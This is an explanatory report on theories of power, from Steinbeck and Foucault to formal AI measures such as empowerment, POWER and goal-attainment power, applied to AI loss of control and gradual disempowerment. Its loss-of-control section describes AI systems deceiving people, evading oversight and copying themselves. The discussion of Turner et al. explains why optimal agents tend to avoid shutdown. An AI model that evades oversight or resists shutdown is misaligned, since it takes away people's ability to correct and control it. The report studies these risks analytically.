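# Dispersed power and agent-centred measures of power

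## Can control be lost when nobody takes it?

Social and political theorists disagree about what power is. In ordinary speech, and in much scholarship, power belongs to somebody, such as a minister, a landlord, a company or an army. A second tradition treats it as something that runs through institutions, habits and technical systems and need not belong to anyone. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who have written formulas for power work within the first tradition, since their formulas can be applied only after someone has specified whose power to measure. The two traditions have mostly developed separately, but both bear on the worry that human beings could lose control of their own societies without any person or machine having taken it from them.

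A scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a novel about farming families driven off their land in Oklahoma during the Depression, illustrates the difficulty. Men speaking for the landowners tell tenant families to leave because the soil is failing and one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families. They say the decision is the bank's, not theirs. When the tenants object that a bank is only made of men, the landowners' men reply that every man in a bank may hate what the bank does, yet the bank does it anyway. They call the bank a monster and say that "Men made it, but they can't control it."

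Later a tractor arrives to knock down one of the houses. The driver is the son of a man the tenant knows, and he has taken the work for three dollars a day. The tenant says he will be in the window with a rifle. The driver answers that shooting him would do no good, because the tenant would hang and another man would be on the tractor long before then. When the driver says the orders came from the bank, the tenant says he will go after its president and directors. But the driver has heard that the bank gets its own orders from "the East", which told it to make the land show a profit or close. The tenant asks where it stops, and whom he can shoot. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," the driver says, adding that maybe the property is doing it.

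The tenant is treating two questions as one: who has lost the ability to affect what happens, and who, if anyone, has gained it. He knows that he has lost it, even before he has found a culprit, because he could stay on the land and farm it and now he can't. But he can't tell who has gained it. The driver has gained a wage but no say over where the tractor goes. The president of the bank presumably has more say than the driver, yet someone in the East could close his bank.

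Steinbeck leaves several answers open. Somebody in the East may have made the decision, in which case the tenant lacks only a name and an address. The bank itself may have made it, as an organisation that reaches decisions none of its staff would have reached alone. Or nobody may have gained what the tenant lost. The testimony is poor, because the driver is repeating what a fellow told him and the owner men obviously benefit from describing themselves as helpless. Even if nobody gained what he lost, the tenant doesn't accept that as a reason to give up. He says the situation is not like lightning or earthquakes, because men made it and can change it.

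One party can lose power without another gaining it. During the drought, dust and failed crops had taken away much of what these families could do, and nobody gained the power they lost. Eviction looks more like a transfer, because someone ends up with the land. In between are cases where each participant loses room to manoeuvre because each has to keep pace with the others, and their losses may not be matched by anyone's gains.

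### Agents, structures and two senses of power

An *agent* is anything that can act and could have acted otherwise. People are agents, and on many accounts so are organised groups such as companies and trade unions. A *structure* is the set of standing conditions within which agents act. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes describe these conditions as constraints and opportunities, together with the roles and norms that guide behaviour. An *institution* is a lasting and organised piece of structure, such as a court, a property law or a bank. Some institutions also look like agents. A bank is part of the structure a farmer has to live within, but it also grants loans and calls them in. Much of the confusion in Steinbeck's scene arises because the bank seems to be both structure and agent.

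"Power" also has two senses that are easy to confuse. *Power to* is the ability to do something or bring something about, while *power over* is the ability to make someone else do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the first sense to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, and the second to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the second sense its best-known form, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Some philosophers treat power over as a kind of power to, namely the ability to impose one's will. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, regard the two as separate concepts that no single theory should try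 to merge.

The tenant has lost the "power to" plant, stay and feed his children, and he is looking for a person who has "power over" him. "Power to" doesn't require a second person, since even a castaway has some, so someone can lose it without anyone else gaining power over them. Anyone who recognised only "power over" would have to find the man in the East or deny that the tenant's case involved power.

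Hobbes and Weber differ about which sense of power is basic, but they agree that power is an ability that somebody has. On this agent-centred view, power always has a bearer, the person, group or thing to which we attribute it. Hayward and Lukes use the example of a landlord who refuses to let to black families. We can identify the landlord, describe how the refusal harmed the families, and say what the landlord could have done instead.

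The other idea is that power can be a feature of arrangements. An example from the same dialogue is the housing market of an older American city. Over several decades, factories moved away and middle-class white families left for the suburbs, looking for lower taxes and better public services. The city's tax base shrank just as large numbers of black families were arriving from the rural South and needed affordable housing. Poor and black residents ended up with far worse housing, though hardly any of the people whose choices produced that result had intended it. Dispersed power here means power of this kind, which is said to operate through practices, institutions or systems without belonging to an identifiable agent. Hayward and Lukes, whose dialogue ends with Steinbeck's tractor driver, disagree about whether it should be called power at all.

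The idea that power is dispersed has a weaker and a stronger form, and the difference matters for measuring power. In the weaker form, social arrangements distribute abilities unequally. For example, the rules of the housing market leave a suburban homeowner with more options than a city renter. The philosopher Martin Saar has pointed out that this is still basically a theory about individuals, because the arrangement's effects lie in what particular people can and cannot do. If only the weaker form is true, measuring each person's abilities before and after the arrangement changes should capture most of what matters. The stronger form adds that arrangements also shape who the actors are, including what they want and what they regard as possible. The agent whose power is being measured is then partly a product of the arrangement, so changing the arrangement can change the standard of measurement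 as well as the power being measured.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. She argued that power is a relation and exists only in action. In her view, power could be "widely dispersed and diffused" in a society whose members still lived under tight domination. So evidence that no one holds much power does not show that people are free.

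### Loss of control, with and without a powerful AI

Official definitions of AI risk tend to start from a machine, which gives people an identifiable target to act against. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as a risk that arises when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions for this: the systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving people, evading oversight or copying themselves to new machines; they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully;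 and people must deploy them where they have enough access to do damage.

A footnote in the same document distinguishes this *active* loss of control from a *passive* kind, in which people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that human control weakens. The chapter then sets the passive kind aside, and the document covers only part of it later, under the heading of human autonomy. The three conditions apply only to active loss, since passive loss can happen without a system that deceives anyone or resists being switched off.

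*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both passively ceding control and having it undermined as loss of control. It covers cases involving one AI system or many, including slow changes in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, contrasts them with conventional accounts in which AI systems seize control rapidly. The slow version is usually called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems.

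Even here, the wording often implies a recipient. If AI systems "accrue" influence, the systems have collectively gained something. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that humans can lose it through disruption alone, whether or not any AI gains it. Their example is a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and so goes hungry.

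The European definition concerns power over a model, while Chin and colleagues are concerned with people's power to get the things they care about. A country might keep a working off switch on every AI system it uses but be unable to press any of those switches because its hospitals, payrolls and tax offices would stop working. It would have lost no power by the European definition, but it may have lost a great deal by Chin and colleagues' standard.

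The broader definition has a drawback, which Chin and colleagues partly acknowledge. On their account, people have been losing control, in varying degrees, for a very long time, and even a drought would count as a loss of control. A useful definition has to distinguish the loss that people fear from ordinary misfortune and dependence, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a demanding test. Control is lost only if humans lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Depending on machines or temporarily delegating to them is not enough. By that test, the tenant's last remark, that people can change what people have made, matters more than whether he finds the man who gave the order.

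Another objection, which Chin and colleagues report from earlier work, is that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Steinbeck's tenants are a fair counterexample. They had borrowed against the farm years before, the bank already owned it, and they kept only part of what they grew. They had little control over their lives, but they still had much to lose before they ended up on the road to California.

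How people define loss of control affects where they look for danger. If control can be lost only to a powerful AI, it makes sense to examine AI systems one at a time for dangerous capabilities. But suppose employers use AI to choose staff, banks use it to approve loans, ministries to draft rules and newspapers to select stories, and each system is mediocre, obedient and easy to replace with a rival product. Every system would pass its examination, yet people might still find that voting, striking and complaining changed less and less. Whether anything like this is likely is disputed. People can also make the opposite mistake. By describing a system as one that nobody controls, they can help a board of directors, or one unusually capable AI, hide the power it holds. A good measure of power would have to distinguish power that is dispersed from power that is hidden.

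The measures of power that AI researchers have built are *agent-indexed*, meaning that researchers must specify an agent, its actions and its environment before they can calculate its power. It is unclear whether such measures can describe humanity losing control to many automated systems when no single AI is powerful. They might at least record the loss by treating humanity as the agent, without identifying who gained power, but only if humanity is enough of an agent to have measurable power.

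This report starts with the formal measures because they show exactly what one has to specify to get a number. It then covers theories that weaken or reject the link between power and an owner: Michel Foucault's account of power that nobody owns, Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann's view that power circulates through society much as money does, work on who shapes the rules of the world economy, the thesis that technology has become autonomous, and actor-network theory, which distributes agency among people and things. The next sections cover the dispute over whether power must belong to someone, the full gradual disempowerment argument, the limits on what any regulator can control, and the case for treating humanity as a group agent. Later sections build on this material to test the measures on a case where many systems, none of them powerful, have displaced human control, and then discuss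 what anyone could track in real institutions.

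## Formal measures that assign power to an agent

A corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 with a wall at each end, is enough to show how AI researchers calculate power. A woman stands on one of the squares. At each time step, she can move one square left, move one square right or stay where she is. If she tries to move into a wall, she stays on the same square.

Researchers call a full description of the situation at one moment the *state*, which here is just the number of her square. Her *actions* are the three moves. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. This corridor is *deterministic* because every chance is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, a step right from square 2 might take her to square 3 only eight times in ten. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "go right until you reach the wall", and it may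 make some choices at random. The *horizon* is the number of ticks a researcher looks ahead.

Three measures built from these ingredients have shaped the AI literature on power. All of them measure "power to" rather than "power over".

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005, in a paper whose subtitle calls it a universal "agent-centric" measure of control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew as an example. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't reach that view by imagining the rest of their lives with and without it. On this account, people also prefer being rich to being poor, or free to imprisoned, partly because it leaves them better prepared for whatever comes.

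The formula for empowerment comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as a noisy communication channel from what an agent does now to what it senses later. Empowerment is the most information the agent could send through that channel.

To calculate it, start with some random way of choosing actions, written p(a), which gives the probability of each action a. Let A stand for the action and S′ for the state that the agent later senses. To someone who doesn't know the action, the result is uncertain, and Shannon's *entropy*, H(S′), expresses that uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely results have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the one that occurred. Learning the action usually removes some of the uncertainty, and H(S′ | A) is the amount that remains on average. The difference is the *mutual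 information* between action and result:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Mutual information depends on how the agent chooses. If the woman always steps right, she sends no information, because anyone could have predicted her action. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any p(a) could produce, and empowerment is the capacity of the line from actions to sensed states:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

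In a deterministic world the action determines the result, so H(S′ | A) is zero, and H(S′) is largest when all the reachable results are equally likely. Empowerment then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. From square 2, with a horizon of two ticks, the woman has nine sequences of moves, but they end on only four squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. From square 1 she can reach only three squares in two ticks, which gives 1.58 bits. If someone bricks her into a single square, every sequence has the same result, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, however many sequences she has. Salge and colleagues regard zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

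The woman must be able to tell the results apart. Suppose she can't see the squares' numbers and senses only whether she is in the lit half of the corridor (squares 1 and 2) or the dark half. She can still walk from square 2 to any of the four squares, but her empowerment is now only 1 bit. Her actions must also cause the results. If a man carries an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, his carrying it will be correlated with wet streets but won't cause them. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, in which an experimenter sets the action from outside and records what follows.

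Taking the maximum over p(a) can give a much higher value than assuming that every action is equally likely. In the corridor the difference is small. Three of the nine sequences from square 2 end on square 1 and only one ends on square 4, so equally likely sequences give a mutual information of 1.89 bits instead of 2. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) gives an example where the difference is large. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all 100 are equally likely, an observer can predict the result almost perfectly without knowing the action, so the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose between two results. Mutual information reaches its maximum, exactly 1 bit, when the agent picks the unusual action half the time.

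The distortion can grow with the horizon. Jung and colleagues also describe a world of three states, one of which is a trap that the agent cannot leave. In another state, the agent has two actions with different results. As the horizon lengthens from one step to five, more of the possible action sequences end in the trap, and the effective number of results falls from 2 to 1.14 if all sequences are equally likely. The figure based on capacity stays at 2 because the maximum gives no extra weight to sequences that lead to the same result.

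The drawback is that empowerment fully counts options an agent may never use. If the 100 actions were unlabelled buttons, a person might press them for an hour without finding the one that matters, and her empowerment would still be 1 bit. Empowerment measures what an agent could do and does not predict what it will do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, likewise treat the p(a) that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a state rather than a prediction of what the agent will do. A separate hypothesis about behaviour is that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their empowerment, but Salge and colleagues did not consider the evidence for it conclusive.

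When chance affects the results of actions, counting the possible results is not enough. Researchers then usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every action equal probability, raises the probability of actions whose results differ most from the average, and repeats this step until the answer barely changes.

For any one agent, much of this chance comes from other people's actions. Suppose a caretaker tosses a coin at each tick to decide whether to lock a door between squares 2 and 3. The woman is on square 2 and can either try the door or stay put. Her empowerment over one tick would be 1 bit if the door were always open and 0 if it were always locked. With the caretaker's coin, it is 0.32 bits. If a lamp shows her, before she chooses, whether the door is locked, her average empowerment rises to 0.5 bits, although the caretaker behaves exactly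 as before. Salge and colleagues report more generally that being able to tell which situation it is in never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

### POWER

Empowerment does not measure the value of outcomes, so a square with a fortune on it adds no more than an empty one. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues, introduced a measure that includes value. This measure, written POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word, reflects how well an agent could do on average across many different aims.

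They represent an aim by a *reward function*, R, which assigns a number to each state. They also use a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward one tick later is worth γ times as much, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. For each reward function there is an *optimal value*, V(s, R), the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy could earn from state s onwards. POWER averages this over a probability distribution of reward functions:

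POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into something like a reward per time step.

Suppose the reward on each square of the corridor is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A very patient woman would walk to the best square she could reach and stay there. The best of k such rewards averages k/(k + 1), so her POWER is about 4/5 if she can reach all four squares and 2/3 if a locked door confines her to two. If she is confined to one square, her POWER is still 1/2, the average reward on a single square, but her empowerment is 0. A person with no choice therefore scores 0 for empowerment but not for POWER, so it makes no sense to compare the two figures directly.

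The paper is best known for a theorem about what optimal agents tend to do. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single room and the other to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can stay for good in whichever room it picks. There are 24 ways to place four different rewards in the four rooms, one in each, and in 18 of them the best room is off the hall. A patient agent that acts optimally will therefore choose the hall in three-quarters of the cases, whatever the four rewards are.

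Turner and his colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the futures that remain open after action X include a relabelled copy of all those open after action Y. Then, under some technical conditions, X is at least as good a choice as Y for at least half of the ways of reassigning the rewards among the states. The result bears on AI because shutdown, like the single room, often leaves an agent with one future, while continuing to run leaves it with many.

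The theorem applies only to environments that have the required symmetry and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. It also concerns optimal policies, and no one has shown that training produces them in realistic settings. "At least half" is a proportion of the possible reassignments of reward, not a forecast about the rewards developers write or the motives an AI system ends up with. A system whose reward is highest in the single room will go there. The theorem gives good support to the claim that keeping options open serves most aims, but much weaker support to the claim that actual AI systems will seek power.

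### Goal-attainment power

POWER assumes an agent that always does the best thing for whatever aim it has, but people misread instructions, follow habits and misjudge one another. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) replaces the perfect agent with a model of how a person would behave. Its measure is meant to let an AI system protect people's power without guessing what they want.

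A goal, in their sense, is a set of states in which some wish would count as fulfilled. The calculation takes each possible goal g and estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if she pursued it. That estimate depends on a model of her behaviour, which in the 2025 version mixes habit with imperfect deliberation and includes her expectations of other people. The individual's power, in bits, is then

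I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tenant farmer in *The Grapes of Wrath* might want to stay on the land, find work in the nearest town or find work in California. Before the landowners send the tractor, he is certain to stay if he tries to, and he has an even chance of finding work in each place if he tries there. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, and his power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. If he could have achieved any of the three for certain, his power would have been log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. After the eviction, his chance of staying is 0, so the sum falls to ½ and his power falls to −1 bit. The 2025 version allows negative values, which indicate that a person has very little control over what happens.

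The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results. The second person can reach four goals, each with probability ½. With ζ = 1, both people would score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the second person scores 0, which seems closer to the ordinary meaning of power.

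A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), turns this preference into an axiom, under which shifting some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase a person's power. Together with the other axioms, this requires ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose the tenant's chance of work in town rises to ¾ and his chance in California drops to ¼. With ζ = 2, his power before the eviction rises from 0.58 to 0.70 bits. He might not consider this a gain if his goal was California, but the calculation deliberately leaves out which goal he holds.

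Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. In a one-off choice among k outcomes, a person who can bring about any of them at will scores log₂ k. A person who gets each outcome with probability 1/k whatever she does scores −log₂ k only if ζ = 2. The symmetry is a tidy convention, but it gives little reason to think that people's power really varies in that way.

The model of behaviour can matter as much as the exponent. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks from a menu and sometimes picks the wrong item. If she is ten times as likely to choose the item she wants as any particular alternative, then with nine items she gets what she wants 56 per cent of the time, and her goal-attainment power is 1.47 bits. With forty items she succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, and her power drops to 0.74 bits. Empowerment would instead rise from 3.17 to 5.32 bits, because every extra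 item is another result that she could in principle select. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the two measures can diverge much further than this, and a later section covers their proof.

Measured power also depends on which goals are listed. The 2026 version requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so a person's present situation always counts as one goal attained, and their power can't fall below zero. If the tenant's list gains a fourth goal, being on the road with his belongings, which he could achieve for certain both before and after the eviction, his power falls from 1.32 bits to 0.58, ignoring discounting. He loses 0.74 bits on this list and 1.58 bits on the old one, although the eviction affects his life in the same way. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that having to specify goals allows both mistakes and manipulation. They suggest making every possible state a goal,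 so that the world model determines the list. Someone must still decide how finely that model divides the world into states.

### What a researcher has to specify first

None of these formulas yields a number until someone has supplied the following:

- An *agent boundary*, the line between what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment. If the woman in the corridor carries a key and the key counts as part of her, unlocking the door is one of her actions. If it hangs in the caretaker's office, a locked door is simply a feature of her world. Where to draw this line for people and their tools is itself in dispute.
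- A set of actions. If the modeller forgets that she can shout to the caretaker, her power will come out too low.
- A model of how everyone else behaves. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over what the other party is likely to do and fold the result into the transition probabilities, which is how the caretaker's coin reduced her empowerment to 0.32 bits. For a citizen of a real country, this item covers every other person, firm and automated system that affects her.
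- A horizon, or a discount factor that does a similar job. Over one tick her empowerment is 1.58 bits on square 2 and 1 bit on square 1. Over three ticks it is 2 bits on both, and the advantage of standing in the middle has disappeared.
- For POWER and goal-attainment power, a set of goals, in the form of either a distribution of reward functions or a list. Empowerment needs no goals, but every distinguishable result then counts equally, including results that nobody would ever want.

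Goal-attainment power also requires a model of the agent's own behaviour. Empowerment instead assumes the most informative choice of actions, and POWER assumes the optimal policy.

With these items, a researcher could calculate the power of Steinbeck's tenant, the tractor driver and the president of the bank before and after the eviction. Each calculation is separate, so the losses and gains don't have to balance. The researcher could also treat the bank as an agent and calculate its power. Otherwise, everything the bank does counts as part of the tenant's surroundings, and the figures show only his loss.

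## Foucault on power that nobody owns

Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher who wrote histories of the prison, the asylum and sexuality, thought that people who start by asking who holds power will misunderstand how it works. Anyone using the formal measures has to start with that question. Foucault instead started with practices, such as how a school seats its pupils or how a doctor questions a patient, and asked what these practices led people to do and become.

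In *Two Lectures* (1976), Foucault argued that since the Middle Ages European lawyers had built their thinking around the monarch, some to justify royal power and others to limit it. Both camps assumed that power sits in one place, so the usual question became who may hold it and how far it extends. Hobbes had asked how the separate wills of many people could combine into one sovereign, whereas Foucault wanted to know how a multitude of small pressures turns people into subjects in the first place.

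### Power from below

Foucault told his audience that power is "never in anybody's hands". People exercise power without owning it as they own money, and those who exercise it are also subject to it. His *Discipline and Punish* (1975) gives the example of a late seventeenth-century order for towns struck by plague. An official called a syndic locked each household in from the outside and called every inhabitant to the window by name each day. He handed the keys to an intendant, who reported to the magistrates. The syndic controlled his neighbours but was confined almost as strictly as they were, and he faced execution if he left his street. Steinbeck's tractor driver, who flattens a house on orders he can't change, is in a similar position.

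Foucault often said that power circulates, but in a 1978 lecture in *Security, Territory, Population* he denied that it is a substance or a fluid. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he defines power as the name we give to "a complex strategical situation in a particular society". The situation consists of many unequal relations, such as those between parents and children or employers and workers. These relations exist within economic, family and sexual life, not above it. Power "comes from below" in the sense that large dominations, such as the rule of one class over another, could not last without these small relations.

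In his 1976 lectures, Foucault objected that explaining social practices by the interests of the ruling class is too easy, because such explanations can account for opposite facts equally well. His example is the confinement of the mad, which a familiar explanation attributes to the ruling bourgeoisie locking them up because they were useless for production. The same reasoning could equally explain the ruling class repressing childhood sexuality to save energy for work, or encouraging it to breed more workers.

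Foucault proposed starting the analysis with the families, doctors and others around the mad person, who had their own reasons for shutting someone away and developed ways of doing it. In the nineteenth century those techniques proved politically useful and sometimes profitable, and the state took them over. On this account, the bourgeoisie came to care about the methods of controlling the mad but never about the mad themselves. This is a claim about the order of events, so historians can check it. If ministries designed the methods first and families adopted them later, Foucault was wrong about that case.

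This account includes many agents, and Foucault told his listeners to identify them. He denied only that any one of them, or all of them together, owned the result. He also warned against concluding that everyone has an equal share of power.

### Strategies without a strategist

Foucault's most disputed claim is that power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because people exercise power with aims, which they often state frankly at the local level. They are nonsubjective because people's local tactics connect and spread until they form a system with a clear logic that nobody chose.

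In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, for example, doctors warned parents about the dangers of children's sexuality and told them to keep watch. The doctors and parents each knew what they were trying to do, but the arrangement kept shifting. Eventually, psychiatrists who examined the children began to question the sexuality of the adults, which presumably few of the parents who first sought advice had wanted.

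In his 1984 essay *Foucault on Freedom and Truth*, the philosopher Charles Taylor objected to Foucault's idea that power can have purposes that belong to nobody. He accepted that actions can add up to patterns no one planned. But he held that anyone who finds a strategy in such a pattern has to explain how it arises from what people were trying to do, since otherwise "strategy" is only a metaphor. Economists can give this kind of explanation for a falling price, which no seller wants but which results from sellers trying to undercut each other.

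The account of the asylum supplies most of what Taylor asked for. People invent techniques for local reasons, others notice that some of them are useful, and those techniques attract money and official support. The people involved at each step have their own aims, but nobody planned the overall pattern. This makes the idea coherent, but historians have to show it again for each case, and a historian who cannot say who kept a technique going, and why, has not found a strategy. Foucault later wrote in *The Subject and Power* (1983) that talk of mechanisms of power makes sense only if we suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others".

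### Discipline and the normal person

Foucault thought that political theorists paid too much attention to prohibition. In an interview included in *Michel Foucault* (Hendricks, 2014), a selection of quotations for students, he asked whether anyone would obey a power that only forbade things. He answered that power also produces things, including pleasure, knowledge and ways of talking.

Foucault uses *discipline* to mean techniques that make people both more capable and more manageable. A school assigns each pupil a place, divides the day into lessons, sets exercises, ranks the results, and rewards or punishes. Its pupils learn both to read and to sit still. Foucault claimed that institutions had fitted work, communication and supervision together more and more closely, not that Europeans had become steadily more obedient since the eighteenth century.

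These techniques depend on records. Foucault contrasted the plague town with the older treatment of lepers, whom towns drove out as a group without distinguishing between them. In the plague town, officials wrote down everyone's name, age and sex and noted every illness, death and complaint. He argued that nineteenth-century asylums, prisons and reformatories combined the two methods. They separated the abnormal from the normal, as towns had done with lepers, then examined each abnormal person, as the syndics had examined each household. *Normalisation* is this practice of measuring people against a standard and correcting those who fall short of it.

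Foucault thought that such practices could produce new kinds of person. In earlier law, sodomy was a confused category of forbidden acts. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists and jurists wrote about the homosexual as a type of person, with subtypes, which allowed doctors and courts to extend their control. This classification also gave the people it described a way to answer back, and they began to demand recognition on their own behalf, often using the medical vocabulary that doctors had used to disqualify them.

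This is the stronger form of dispersed power. A modeller who compares a person's power before and after such a change has to decide whether both measurements are of the same subject.

### The empty tower

The Panopticon was a design for a prison by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), who thought it would also suit schools, workshops and hospitals. The cells form a ring around a central tower. Each cell has an outer window and another facing the tower, so the light behind the prisoner shows his outline to anyone in the tower. Side walls keep him from seeing his neighbours or plotting with them. Blinds and zigzag passages inside the tower keep him from knowing whether anyone is there.

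The prisoner therefore has to behave as though someone were always watching. Foucault emphasised that it no longer matters who watches. The director's friends or servants could do it, and the observation room could even be empty for a while. The prisoner applies the pressure to himself and "becomes the principle of his own subjection".

Suppose one prisoner has a piece of chalk. Each night he can leave his wall bare or draw a ship, a horse or a tree, and in the morning he sees the result. Drawing is against the rules, but at first nobody can see into his cell. After the builders finish the tower, he never draws again, even though nobody ever sits in it.

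His empowerment is 2 bits both before and after, because he still has four actions with four distinguishable results, and the maximum still includes drawings he would no longer consider making.

Empowerment does fall if somebody in the tower interferes. If a warder is there on half the nights, at random, and has any drawing washed off before morning, the prisoner's empowerment drops to 0.81 bits. It would average 1 bit if a lamp showed him in advance whether the tower was occupied, so the blinds reduce his empowerment by about a fifth of a bit. But if the warder let the drawings stand and flogged him for them, the prisoner's empowerment over one night would still be 2 bits, because the drawings would be as easy to tell apart as before.

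Goal-attainment power can do better because it includes a model of how the prisoner would really behave. If his goals are the four possible walls and ζ = 2, his power before the tower is 2 bits, because he would achieve whichever wall he wanted. If the tower then meant that he would bring himself to draw only one time in ten when he wanted a picture, the sum would be 1 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.03 and his power would fall to 0.04 bits, even though the tower is empty and the chalk still works.

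That result depends on the invented figure of one in ten. Heitzig and Potham's model of behaviour could represent a prisoner who leaves the wall bare from habit or because he wrongly expects a warder to wipe it. Fear of a flogging is harder to include. In the calculation, he pursues only the picture, so he might draw it and accept the punishment. A modeller could address this by adding "a picture and no flogging" to the list of goals.

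Even then, the measure would not capture the change that interested Foucault most. Suppose the prisoner comes to prefer a bare wall and to think of himself as a reformed man, but could still draw a ship if he wanted to. His goal-attainment power is again 2 bits, because the calculation doesn't depend on which goals he holds. A measure of this kind therefore gives the same result for a man who has freely given up drawing and one whom the prison has trained not to want to draw.

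The missing power is just as hard to find in the warder. If the prisoners behave the same way whether or not he climbs the stairs, his choice has no effect on their conduct, and his empowerment over it is 0 bits. This fits Foucault's remark that anyone can operate the machine. But power that seems to belong to nobody on a single night may belong to whoever can change the building. The prison's governor could open the blinds or pull down the tower, and a researcher would find this power by measuring a wider set of actions over a longer horizon.

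Foucault's account of the Panopticon's inmates interprets a plan for a prison, so it is weak evidence about how real prisoners behave. A real prisoner could test whether anyone was watching by making a small chalk mark and waiting to see what happened, so an empty tower would probably stop controlling prisoners unless someone was occasionally punished.

The anthropologist David Graeber thought that theorists influenced by Foucault had lost sight of this kind of plain force. In *Beyond Power/Knowledge* (2006), he describes graduate students reading in university libraries about the declining importance of coercion. If they had insisted on entering without a valid identity card, armed men would have come to remove them. Graeber also argues that violence requires far less knowledge of its victim than other ways of influencing people, because an attacker can predict the effects of a blow to the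 head without understanding anything about the person.

Graeber's complaint applies better to Foucault's followers than to Foucault himself, and Graeber concedes that his history of their popularity is a little unfair. The plague order threatened people with death for leaving the house, and Foucault wrote that power probably always needs violence or consent, and often uses both. But his account of the Panopticon makes the threat of violence easy to forget. A full model of the prison would have to include the people who carry out the punishments.

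### Acting on people who are free

*The Subject and Power* gives Foucault's clearest definition of power, as action upon the actions of other people, including actions they have not yet taken. In his account, people exercise power by shaping what others are likely to do. They may tempt them, make an action easier or harder, or, at the extreme, forbid it. Foucault distinguished power from *capacity*, the ability to use, change or destroy things, which is closer to what empowerment measures.

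Power therefore requires the other person to have a choice. Foucault wrote that a slave in chains is under physical constraint, not in a power relation. In this sense, no one could exercise power over someone bricked into a single square, with an empowerment of zero, although most people would call her utterly powerless.

The definition also answers one common criticism. According to Schubert's *Freedom as Critique*, Jürgen Habermas, Axel Honneth, Nancy Fraser and Taylor all objected that power determines Foucault's subjects so thoroughly that freedom and resistance become inconceivable. Koopman (2010) replies in *Revising Foucault* that Habermas misread Foucault as simply opposing modern power to modern freedom. Allen, in *The Politics of Our Selves*, likewise finds resources in Foucault's work for an account of agency and autonomy. A definition can't prove that people formed by discipline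 can resist it, but the history of homosexuality is some evidence that they can.

The same definition makes another objection harder to answer. Teaching a child to read, advertising soap and threatening a witness are all actions upon actions, so almost everything people do together seems to involve power. Fraser complained in *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981) that Foucault used one word for too many different things. The political theorist Michael Walzer, writing in 1983, worried about how this affects political judgement. Prisons and schools may use similar techniques in a liberal state and a totalitarian one, but the state determines whether anyone can safely resist them.

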